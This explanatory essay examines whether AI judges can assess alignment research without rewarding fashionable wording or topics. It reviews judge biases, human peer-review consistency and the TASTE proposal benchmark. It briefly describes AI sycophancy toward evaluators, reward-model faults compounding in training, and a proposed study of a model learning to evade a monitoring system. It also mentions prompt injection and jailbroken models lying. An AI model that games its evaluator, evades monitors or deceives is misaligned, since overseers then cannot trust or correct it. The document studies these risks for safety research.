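# Can AI judges assess alignment research without rewarding what is fashionable?

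## Automated alignment research, AI judges and the meaning of fashionability

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, including in situations their developers did not foresee. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the aim as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Some of the work is experimental. For example, researchers have fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that this made the models misaligned. Other work is mostly argument, such as attempts to define agency formally. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) calls these empirical and conceptual alignment research, and distinguishes both from the direct work of making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance through its training data.

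### Why laboratories plan to automate it

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team with a four-year deadline, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, and the aim of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI reasoned that people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so methods that depend on human supervision would stop working. The plan already included using AI systems to help evaluate tasks that people find difficult to evaluate.

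By 2026 the plan had been partly carried out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could also work on alignment. The argument for automation is mostly about speed. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of labour, that this work may have to be done fast once AI accelerates AI development, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace, but concedes that success in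 alignment research is very hard to measure.

In automated alignment research, AI agents propose, run or write up the work with little human labour. How far it can go depends on how people can check the results, and Carlsmith sorts research on this basis. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a clear metric improves. In normal science, reviewers ask fuzzier questions, such as whether the experiment was well conducted and whether the interpretation fits the data, but further experiments can settle many disputes. In conceptual research, evaluators can only think and argue about the work, and Carlsmith rates humanity's record there as fairly weak.

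Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), partly because public benchmarks already measure them. Much of alignment research has no such benchmark and consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear success criterion and which humans judge unreliably. The UK AI Security Institute has argued that an automated researcher's errors on these tasks can therefore go unnoticed.

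A person or a model has to score the work on these tasks. At OpenAI, people still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of what the coding agents write. This gets harder to sustain as the agents produce more. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, names research taste as a possible bottleneck and suggests, among other remedies, letting models try many things and filtering the findings afterwards. An AI judge, meaning a language model that scores a piece of research or picks the better of two, could do the filtering. It could also work earlier, choosing which proposals should get computing time, which is the skill that *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) set out to measure. An AI reviewer is an AI judge that reads a whole paper and writes a review as well as a score.

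The judge can also supply the reward in training, where its faults do the most damage. Suppose a judge slightly overrates fashionable wording. Using it to filter proposals lets through a somewhat worse batch, but training a research model on its scores teaches the model to write that way, and the fault grows with every round of training. Carlsmith lists this among the ways evaluation can fail and also calls it sycophancy, meaning that the AI produces content that plays to the biases and flaws of whoever evaluates it.

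### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with a carefully written prompt, which contains an instruction, the material to be judged and often a rubric, or list of criteria. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave their judges six criteria, including accuracy, depth and creativity, and asked them to ignore the order and length of the answers. The model writes a short explanation and then gives a verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested a more structured version, in which the judge gives marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The judge gives its verdict in a separate field, and the verdict does not have to follow from the marks. A rubric therefore makes a judge's reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't guarantee that the criteria produced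 the verdict.

Judges either score items one at a time or choose between two. Scoring takes fewer judgments, since 100 proposals need 100 scores while comparing every pair takes 4,950 verdicts. Choosing between two doesn't require the judge to keep a consistent scale, where a 7 today means the same as a 7 tomorrow, but the order of the two items can introduce errors. The standard precaution is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. In Soumik's version, the verdict stands if both replies agree and otherwise becomes a tie.

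A reward model produces scores that developers use to train another model. In the typical design, as Lukassen and colleagues describe it, developers replace a language model's text output with a single number, then train the model on examples of better and worse items until the better ones score higher. It usually has no rubric to read or explanation to check. Its standard comes from the training examples, so if people preferred longer or more impressive text in those examples, length and impressiveness raise the score. A prompted judge can fill the same role. Pachocki writes that when developers train models towards aligned behaviour, an AI usually evaluates the model's actions against a written specification.

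Both designs need labels, which are the verdicts developers use to train or test a judge, such as an expert's preference or a citation count. The most common measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge's choice matches the label; guessing gives 50%. High pairwise accuracy only shows that the judge agrees with the labels, so if the experts who supplied them favor fashionable work, a judge can score well by favoring it too.

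Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For a string theory textbook, output-focused evaluation means reading the book and trying to follow its claims, while process-focused evaluation means asking about its peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluations mix the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a police investigator believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because an ordinary person could hardly make up a story that good. The same story would be very weak evidence if it came from a superintelligence.

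An AI judge assesses a proposal almost entirely from the output. A human reviewing a colleague's work usually has good reason to think the colleague is trying to do sound research, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI researcher. The assessment therefore depends more on the text, which an author can make look better than the research it describes. People can still evaluate an AI researcher's process in other ways, for example by studying how a model behaves on tasks they can check and asking whether that behaviour carries over to tasks they cannot. The same approach works on the judge, since researchers can learn a good deal about it by changing what it reads and observing how the score changes.

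### Soundness, importance and fashion

An invented proposal helps to separate the qualities that a judge might respond to. Here it is in plain words:

> Language models sometimes drop a correct answer when the user disagrees. We will take 200 questions that a model answers correctly, add a sentence in which the user insists on a wrong answer, and count how often the model changes its answer. We will then train it on 1,000 examples of politely keeping a correct answer, and count again. We will also check that it still changes its answer when the user is right.

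Soundness is whether the methods and reasoning support the stated conclusions. The last sentence of the proposal matters a great deal for soundness, because without it a model that never gave way to anybody would look like a success. Importance is how much the result would matter if it were correct, which depends on how often models give way in real use and what harm follows. Novelty is whether anyone has done the work before. It is separate from importance, though the two are easy to confuse. A repeat of a well-known experiment can be sound and important, and many new experiments are neither. Presentation is the fluency, length, formatting and confidence of the text, apart from what it claims.

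Now the same proposal in fashionable dress:

> As frontier agents approach recursive self-improvement, sycophantic capitulation threatens the foundations of scalable oversight. We construct an adversarial stress test: 200 questions within the model's verified competence, each paired with a user who insists on a false answer. We then apply a targeted alignment intervention (1,000 demonstrations of calibrated assertiveness) and re-measure the capitulation rate, with a control for over-correction when the user is right.

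The experiment and its control are the same, but the vocabulary and framing have changed. A count has become a "capitulation rate", and some training examples have become a "targeted alignment intervention". The new opening ties a modest experiment to recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and to scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI). The topic has stayed the same, though it could also be fashionable or unfashionable. If hundreds of groups study sycophancy and hardly anyone studies what a model does when two legitimate users give it conflicting instructions, a judge might favour the sycophancy proposal just because its topic is popular.

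A work is fashionable, in the sense that matters for a judge, to the extent that its topic, vocabulary or framing is more popular than its soundness and importance explain. Popularity is often earned. Carlsmith notes that ideas about deceptive models and scalable oversight, once purely theoretical, became testable as AI systems improved. Researchers should be drawn to a topic when good experiments on it become possible, and a judge is right to rate such a topic highly. Popularity can also be evidence of merit, as a textbook author's reputation is, when many informed people have compared the alternatives and chosen this one. That evidence is weaker if they followed each other or the funding instead of choosing independently.

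So a correlation between a judge's scores and popularity does not establish bias. Imagine 100 proposals on a popular topic, of which 60 are good, and 100 on an unpopular one, of which 40 are good. A judge that accepts exactly the good ones will accept 60% of the popular proposals and 40% of the unpopular ones. Someone who saw only the acceptance rates might well call the 20-point gap a bias, although the judge gave popularity no weight. To show bias, one has to compare how the judge treats popular and unpopular proposals of equal merit.

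For vocabulary, and to some extent framing, researchers can do this with an edit test: they change one feature of the text, keep the content the same, and see whether the score changes. The two versions above would make a rough test, but it would be better to change vocabulary and framing separately and to check that the edits don't alter the substance. If the second version had called its set-up a "model organism", a term for a model deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it, that would have been an error, and a judge would have been right to mark it down. Framing is also harder to test because the opening sentence makes a claim. If sycophancy does threaten scalable oversight, that claim is relevant to the work's importance, so a higher mark for importance may be fair, but a higher mark for soundness would not be.

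The effect of topic cannot be tested this way, because changing what an experiment is about makes it a different experiment. The alternative is a matched comparison, which compares works that are alike in topic, date or authorship so that these cannot explain a difference in score. To test for topic itself, researchers would match works on everything else they can, including an independent measure of quality, which is usually the hardest to find.

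### Known biases of AI judges

Most general research on AI judges tests simpler cues than fashion. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference as language models' tendency to favour their own responses when judging. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines authority bias as a preference for answers with citations or authoritative references regardless of correctness, and bandwagon bias as a preference for answers that seem to have majority support. It also lists a preference for specific details, including numbers and complex terminology, which is the closest of these biases to the vocabulary part of fashionability.

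An early study, MT-Bench (2023), found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but also that judges of chatbots favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them itself. Judges have changed a good deal since then. Lukassen and colleagues gave the same tests to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Each test starts with a question and two answers, one of them known to be better, and adds a single cue, such as a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. A judge may also change its verdict when given the same prompt again, so they subtract the changes that occur without the cue. If 26 verdicts in 100 change with the cue and 10 in 100 change without it, the effect is 16 percentage points.

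| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
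| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

*Changed verdicts per 100 beyond chance, from Lukassen and colleagues.*

Position bias has nearly disappeared, and claiming that a majority favours an answer has little effect. Padding and citations still affect verdicts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers that had them, whereas the 2026 judges disfavour them. The judges may be right to mark down the citations, which were fake and sometimes implausible, but a test with real ones would be needed to tell. Emotional tone still has a large effect, although rewriting the answers to sound angrier or sadder may also have made them less clear.

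Current judges may still be swayed by fashion, despite the result in the second row. A sentence saying that 90% of people prefer answer B is a crude cue that a model can learn to disregard. A proposal on a popular topic carries no such sentence. The judge has seen the topic many times in its training data, and nothing in the prompt marks this familiarity as something to ignore. The test questions also came largely from school mathematics, science and everyday chat, and each had a reference answer or a preferred response. Alignment proposals have no such reference, and Lukassen and colleagues caution that judgements may depend more on tone and style when there is none.

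Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of impressive vocabulary more directly in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They took factual questions with one right and one wrong answer, and added invented citations, institutional references and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 79% of the time, and 91% of the time when the prompt warned it about authority cues. With the warning, a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, improved from 51%, about the level of guessing, to 75%.

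These results seem to conflict with the finding that the judges of 2026 punish invented citations, but the tests differ. Lukassen and colleagues added only a citation and compared each judge's verdicts with and without it. Yin and colleagues also added jargon and institutions, and they report no results for the undecorated answers, so the judges might have made some of the errors anyway. The warning reduced the errors, but the decoration was always on the wrong answer, so a judge that had merely learned to distrust citations would have improved just as much. Still, the improvement was large enough that the decoration probably caused a fair share of the errors.

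Formatting may sway AI judges when two answers are equally good, but seldom lead them to choose an answer they can identify as wrong. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version, four of the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two human annotators, on a sample of the pairs, chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. When Yin and colleagues gave only the wrong answers professional formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer in 98% of cases. The comparison is loose because Soumik tested different, somewhat older models. Research proposals are more often like Soumik's pairs, since several may be reasonable and no answer key exists.

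Self-preference has been harder to correct than position bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. A laboratory that used one model both to write alignment proposals and to choose among them would risk the same bias.

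Using a judge from another company should reduce self-preference, but it may help less with other errors. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and found that they and the ordinary judges of 2026 tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts (the correlation was 0.95). A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* worries that automated research may not correct itself as human science does, because different human groups make different mistakes, while closely related models may make the same ones.

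When the researchers added a citation, a claimed majority or an emotional tone, or swapped the answers, the median decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts. A filter that uses only the verdicts would miss these shifts, but a training process that uses the probability as its reward would pass them on to the model it trains.

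## Human peer review: how consistent it is and what it favours

Many of the labels for AI judges of research come from human peer review. At a large machine-learning conference, three or four reviewers typically score each paper, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair recommends accepting or rejecting it. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, has twice measured how much the outcome depends on which reviewers a paper gets.

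### Two committees, the same papers

For the 2014 conference, the programme chairs randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers into two committees, which reviewed the chosen papers independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference, where reviewers were not told that any paper had a second committee. The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23% (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

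| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

*Decisions at NeurIPS 2021, from Beygelzimer and colleagues. The 580 include 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews.*

Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Leaving out the withdrawn papers raises the disagreement to 27%.

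Many of these papers were borderline. When the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the area chairs said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and thought the other committee was right in 7%. Some disagreements were more serious, such as when one committee found an incorrect proof that the other had missed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

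The committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. These choices also depend on how many people a paper might interest, so they may be more subjective than a score. But a laboratory that uses an AI judge to find the best few of several hundred proposals needs it to make this kind of distinction, and human verdicts are a poor guide to it.

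Both experiments are several years old, and conferences have become much larger since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate a second committee's decisions. The estimated disagreement was 20–25% from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. The method probably somewhat overstates reviewers' consistency, because it gave 22% when Huang checked it against the 27% from NeurIPS 2021.

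### How well a judge could match these labels

In 2021 the second committee agreed with the first on 77% of the papers. A judge that rejected every paper would have agreed about as often, because the first committee rejected about 77% of them. A judge's raw agreement with accept-or-reject decisions therefore means little without the acceptance rate.

Pairwise accuracy is more informative, and the 2021 results allow a rough estimate of its upper limit. The two committees' average scores had a correlation (ρ) of 0.586. If the scores are normally distributed, the committees would put a randomly chosen pair of papers in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, or about 70%. A judge that agrees with one committee's ordering on 70% of pairs therefore does as well as a second human committee.

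A judge that perfectly measured what the two committees' scores have in common would have a correlation of 0.77 with either committee (the square root of 0.586) and a pairwise accuracy of about 78%. It would disagree with the committee on the other 22% of pairs because of noise in the labels. This limit is higher if a test uses only pairs with very different scores, and lower if the two papers' scores are close or the label comes from a single reviewer.

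However, committees may agree for reasons other than quality. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of a part shared by all reviewers, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They found that the shared part and the personal opinion were about equally large. They call the shared part objective quality, but it would also include any preference that all reviewers hold, such as a liking for popular topics.

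Cortes and Lawrence similarly point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree with each other and still be wrong. *APRES* (2026) found that AI review committees disagreed with one another less than human committees do, but AI judges would also agree if they made the same mistakes.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores with citations, which reflect a paper's popularity as well as its quality. The correlation was close to zero (0.05) among accepted papers and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which therefore vary less. The best predictor of an accepted paper's citations was the reviewers' confidence in their reviews (0.25).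 Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains this, since it could make reviewers more confident and also bring a paper more readers.

### Novel work and familiar topics

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at an American medical school on how reviewers respond to unfamiliar ideas. In it, 142 researchers scored 150 short research proposals on endocrine disease for likely impact, from 1 to 10. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who had written them. A librarian gave every proposal standard medical keywords, and the study measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

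More novel proposals got lower scores overall. A straight-line estimate puts the difference between the least and most novel at 2.7 points, but scores actually rose with novelty at first, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth. Boudreau and colleagues think that reviewers misjudge such proposals because they interpret them through what they already know. They controlled for the applicants' publication records and much else, but they could not assign novelty at random, and they accept that very novel projects may be worse bets on average.

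A penalty like this can push a field towards its current topics even if no reviewer cares about popularity. Reviewers find familiar proposals easier to appreciate and approve more of them. Funded work leads to papers that make the topic more familiar, and the people who write those papers become reviewers. Researchers also give up on ideas that reviewers reject. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier work in which applicants dropped between a third and a half of rejected projects.

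Suppose 100 researchers work on a popular topic and 100 on a new one. Their proposals are equally good, but reviewers fund 30 of the first group and 20 of the second. If half of the 80 rejected researchers on the new topic switch to the popular one, the next round has 140 researchers on the popular topic and 60 on the new one. Real researchers would not all switch to the same topic, so the change would be slower but in the same direction.

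The experiment also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the most distant reviewer and the closest. This effect is more certain than the one for novelty because Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random. They suggest that experts see more of a proposal's problems. If most reviewers in a field work on the popular topic, proposals on that topic would face the harshest reviewers, which might cancel some of the advantage of familiarity.

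So the experiment is only indirect evidence about fashion, because a proposal can combine ideas in a new way or be routine whether its topic is popular or neglected. The experiment does show that some precautions would not help much. Hiding the authors' names did not remove the penalty, and averaging more scores reduces noise but not any bias the reviewers share.

Citations of published papers offer a way to check whether novel work deserves low scores. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan tracked citations to about 1.06 million papers published in 2001 over 14 years in *Bias against novelty in science* (2016). They counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant areas. Only 11% of papers met this definition. The most novel 1% in each field had 40% higher odds than comparable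 papers of being among the most cited 1%, but their citation counts also varied more.

These papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, and more likely only from the fourth year onwards. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. The most novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors (a measure of a journal's average citations) 18% lower than those of comparable papers. A judge trained on early citations or journal prestige would therefore learn to underrate them. Wang and colleagues studied only published work, so we can learn little from their results about novel projects that failed and never became papers.

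Journals' own files suggest that peer review can favour novel work, though it favours conventional work more. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined more than 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including rejected ones. They called a paper novel if it cited some unusual pairs of journals, and conventional if most of its pairs were common, so one paper could be both. The journals accepted 32% of papers on average. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, and 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. The papers that did best were usually both novel and conventional.

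Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Reviewers' recommendations depended little on novelty, but among papers with equally good recommendations, editors' acceptance rate was 7 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. The sample may overstate how much journals favour novelty, because Teplitskiy and colleagues could measure the novelty of most rejected papers only if another journal had published them. About half of the papers that *Cell* rejected are missing for this reason.

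A model by Gross and Bergstrom, which Teplitskiy and colleagues discuss, may reconcile the two sets of results. Reviewers have reason to doubt a surprising idea at first, and a finished paper, unlike a proposal, has results that could change their minds. Unbiased reviewers could therefore reject surprising proposals and welcome surprising papers. If the same holds for AI judges, they are more likely to penalise novelty when choosing which experiments to run than when reviewing the results.

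### Technical ornament and human readers

Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people in fields with little mathematical training were too easily impressed by equations. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this on 200 people with postgraduate degrees, recruited online. Each read two real abstracts, one about food sharing and one about prison and employment, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that announced a mathematical model and gave an equation from an unrelated paper. The equation made no sense in either abstract.

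On average, the nonsense sentence, which contained an equation, raised an abstract's rating by 4.7 points. It raised ratings by 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and by 13.9 among a small group from other fields such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract 1.3 points lower with the sentence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was an edit test in the sense used above, and the edit should have lowered the score if it did anything. However, the participants were not reviewers. Most had a master's degree, and they rated the abstracts quickly for 50 cents.

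Similar experiments with neuroscience have had mixed results. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* describes a study by Weisberg and colleagues in which people with no neuroscience training found bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when they included irrelevant facts about the brain. Students in an introductory neuroscience course reacted the same way, but experts did not. In follow-up work, the effect did not depend on the explanation's length or its jargon, so the study is weaker evidence about vocabulary than it first appears.

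Pictures of brains seem to have less effect. According to *Empirical neuroenchantment*, McCabe and Castel found that people saw more scientific merit in research presented with colourful brain scans than with bar charts or plain text. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate this. There is still some evidence that technical content impresses readers who cannot evaluate it. Reviewers of alignment research usually know the field, but a specialist in experiments, for example, may be unable to evaluate a formal theory of agency.

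### How reviewers' taste for complex words changed

Reviewers' preferences can also change over time, which matters if an AI judge learns from old reviews. Suppose papers with many long words got higher scores in 2018 but not in 2025. Reviewers may have stopped liking long words, or the papers may have changed. Perhaps the better authors used more long words in 2018, but by 2025 anyone could do so with a chatbot. We cannot distinguish these explanations using reviewers' scores alone.

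Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, separated them with a "frozen rater". The human side of the data consists of about 124,600 reviews of 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. The frozen rater is a set of about 82,000 AI reviews of submissions from the same years, which one family of models wrote with one prompt in early 2025. It applied the same standard to every year's papers, so if its response to long words changes from year to year, the papers must have changed. Zheng subtracts this change from the change in the human reviewers' response, and what remains is the change in the reviewers themselves:

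> change in reviewers' preference = change in human response − change in frozen rater's response

Zheng counted words of three or more syllables in each abstract, separating general words from the field's technical terms, and measured how much sentence length varied. The table shows how much higher a paper scored if it was at the 90th percentile on one of these features instead of average, with the other features and the abstract's length held constant.

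| Feature of the abstract | Humans, 2018–2020 | Humans, 2023–2025 | Frozen rater, 2018–2020 | Frozen rater, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long general words | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.109 | 0.094 |
| Long technical terms | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Varied sentence length | 0.045 | 0.052 | −0.020 | −0.001 |

*Difference in review score, in standard deviations, from Zheng.*

Human reviewers used to give slightly higher scores to papers with long words but no longer do, while the AI reviewer still does. Zheng repeated the analysis on 40 random word lists to check that the change in human scoring wasn't an accident of the method, and none showed a comparable decline. The AI reviewer rewarded elaborate general prose, which is more a matter of presentation than of fashion. It gave almost no credit for technical terms, the feature closest to fashionable vocabulary.

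Zheng suggests that elaborate prose stopped being a sign of effort once language models made it easy to produce. The results fit this, but the timing is not very clear, because the human preference was already close to zero in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and had partly recovered by 2022. The method also assumes that changes in the papers affect human and model reviewers similarly. That could be wrong if, for instance, the models saw some of the older papers in training and treat them differently from new ones.

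The study shows whose preferences changed, but not whose are better. Good papers might still contain more long words for reasons unrelated to style, in which case the AI reviewer would be right to score them higher. An edit test of word length would settle this, though it would have to cover more than one family of models. The AI reviewer read whole papers, often in a revised version, while Zheng measured only the abstracts, so the size of the reviewer's preference is less certain than the fact that it stayed the same.

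Correlation with human scores, the usual measure of a judge's success, would not have revealed that the AI reviewer and the human reviewers were rewarding different features of the text. The AI reviewer's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.245, which Zheng considers close to the agreement between human reviewers (around 0.34 in studies of journals). Zheng expects that a judge trained on older reviews will give more weight to complex words, and that authors will gain more from rewriting their papers to suit it.

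## TASTE: AI models and safety researchers compare research proposals

None of the peer-review studies looked specifically at alignment research. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues published TASTE, a benchmark that tests how well models judge AI safety proposals. A model reads two proposals and picks the one it thinks a safety researcher preferred. The best model picked correctly on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Both figures depend heavily on how the team made the proposals and chose the pairs.

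### How the team made the proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical safety research. Full-time researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the safety research group Redwood Research had pitched them. The proposals came from three areas: model organisms, scalable oversight and AI control, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems safe in unfamiliar or adversarial situations.

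Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred questions that could have motivated it. One example is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Defences do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks, and the question is what research would help. The team removed questions that were vague or gave away the original idea and added some of their own, for a total of 45.

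For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals in batches of four. It then graded them and kept the best of each batch, which left 20. An AI agent picked three of the 20 for variety and for resemblance to the human-written proposals, because the team had found this resemblance to be a useful sign of quality. Opus 4.6 then rewrote each pick ten times, and a model chose the best version. This produced 135 proposals in total, each about 250 words long and in the same format.

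One proposal is to test whether a model gets better at evading a monitoring system after seeing it at work. It compares attacks by a model given only the system's specification, a model also given transcripts of its earlier runs under monitoring, and a model also given the system's true settings. The last condition makes the design sounder, because if even the true settings don't help an attacker, whatever the model could learn by watching the system is unlikely to matter in that test.

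### Scoring, discussion and scoring again

The ten researchers came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. For each question, four of them gave each of the three proposals an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher), and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They were instructed to concentrate on the ideas instead of looking for machine-sounding text, and to assume that every proposal answered its question well enough. Only 14% of the scores were 4 or 5.

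The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements for about 12 minutes per question, and each researcher scored the proposals again. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
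|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| Any | 53 | 49 |

*Percentage of preferences that the other pair shared, for proposals answering the same question, from Baig and colleagues. Guessing gives 50%.*

Baig and colleagues describe this as a rise from 53% to 68%, but that comparison both adds discussion and narrows the sample to preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Agreement was higher after discussion only among these strong preferences, which were fewer than a fifth of the total, and it did not rise overall. Some of the gain may come from selection, since a researcher who hears a good objection can become less confident and so leave the strong group. But averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something beyond pooling their scores. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons,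 so the gap between 59% and 68% could be due to chance.

### Why safety researchers disagree

The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. In 9% one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 5% it was unclear how far the proposal answered its question. The remaining 19% fitted no category.

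One pair disagreed about proposals on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The first researcher preferred the simplest proposal, to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, and saw it as a natural first step. The second thought it unoriginal and preferred a proposal related to evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons but kept their original rankings.

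A careful AI judge that knows the literature well could help with the disagreements caused by misreadings, confusing text or missing background, which make up about a third of the total. Experiments could settle many of the disputes about facts. But where researchers weigh novelty against feasibility differently, there may be no correct answer. The judge then has to adopt someone's weights, most likely those of the people who supplied its labels.

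### How the 77% estimate works

TASTE contains only pairs on which one researcher had a clear opinion, meaning that the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. These rules left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The two proposals in a pair could answer different questions, because the overall scores share one scale. They do so in 74 pairs and answer the same question in the other 18.

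To estimate how often another researcher would agree with a label, Baig and colleagues used scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who gave it. They drew one score at random for each proposal in a pair from different questions, because often nobody else had scored both. Suppose A is labelled better than B, and two other researchers gave A a 4 and a 2, while two gave B a 3 and a 1. A scores higher in three of the four equally likely draws (4 against 3, 4 against 1, and 2 against 1), so a draw agrees with the label 75% of the time. Over the 85 pairs that did not end in a tie, agreement was 77%.

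The 77% estimate could have ranged from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs the team removed when capping appearances. A more common measure, which uses only people who scored both proposals, gives 83%, but Baig and colleagues could apply it to only 50 pairs. They think 77% is slightly too low because researchers use the scale differently. However, it could also be slightly too high because they checked their filters on the same data that produced it.

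The 77% applies only to these selected pairs. Two of these researchers, judging an ordinary pair of proposals for the same question before any discussion, agreed little more often than chance. The 77% is also not an upper limit for a judge, for the same reason as with the NeurIPS committees.

### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Each model read the same instructions as the researchers and gave a probability that the first proposal was preferred. The team averaged these probabilities over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the motivating questions. They mostly set the models to the highest reasoning effort available, which lets a model write more before it answers.

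| | All pairs (92) | Different questions (74) | Same question, shown (18) | Same question, hidden (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60 | 69 | 31 | 47 |
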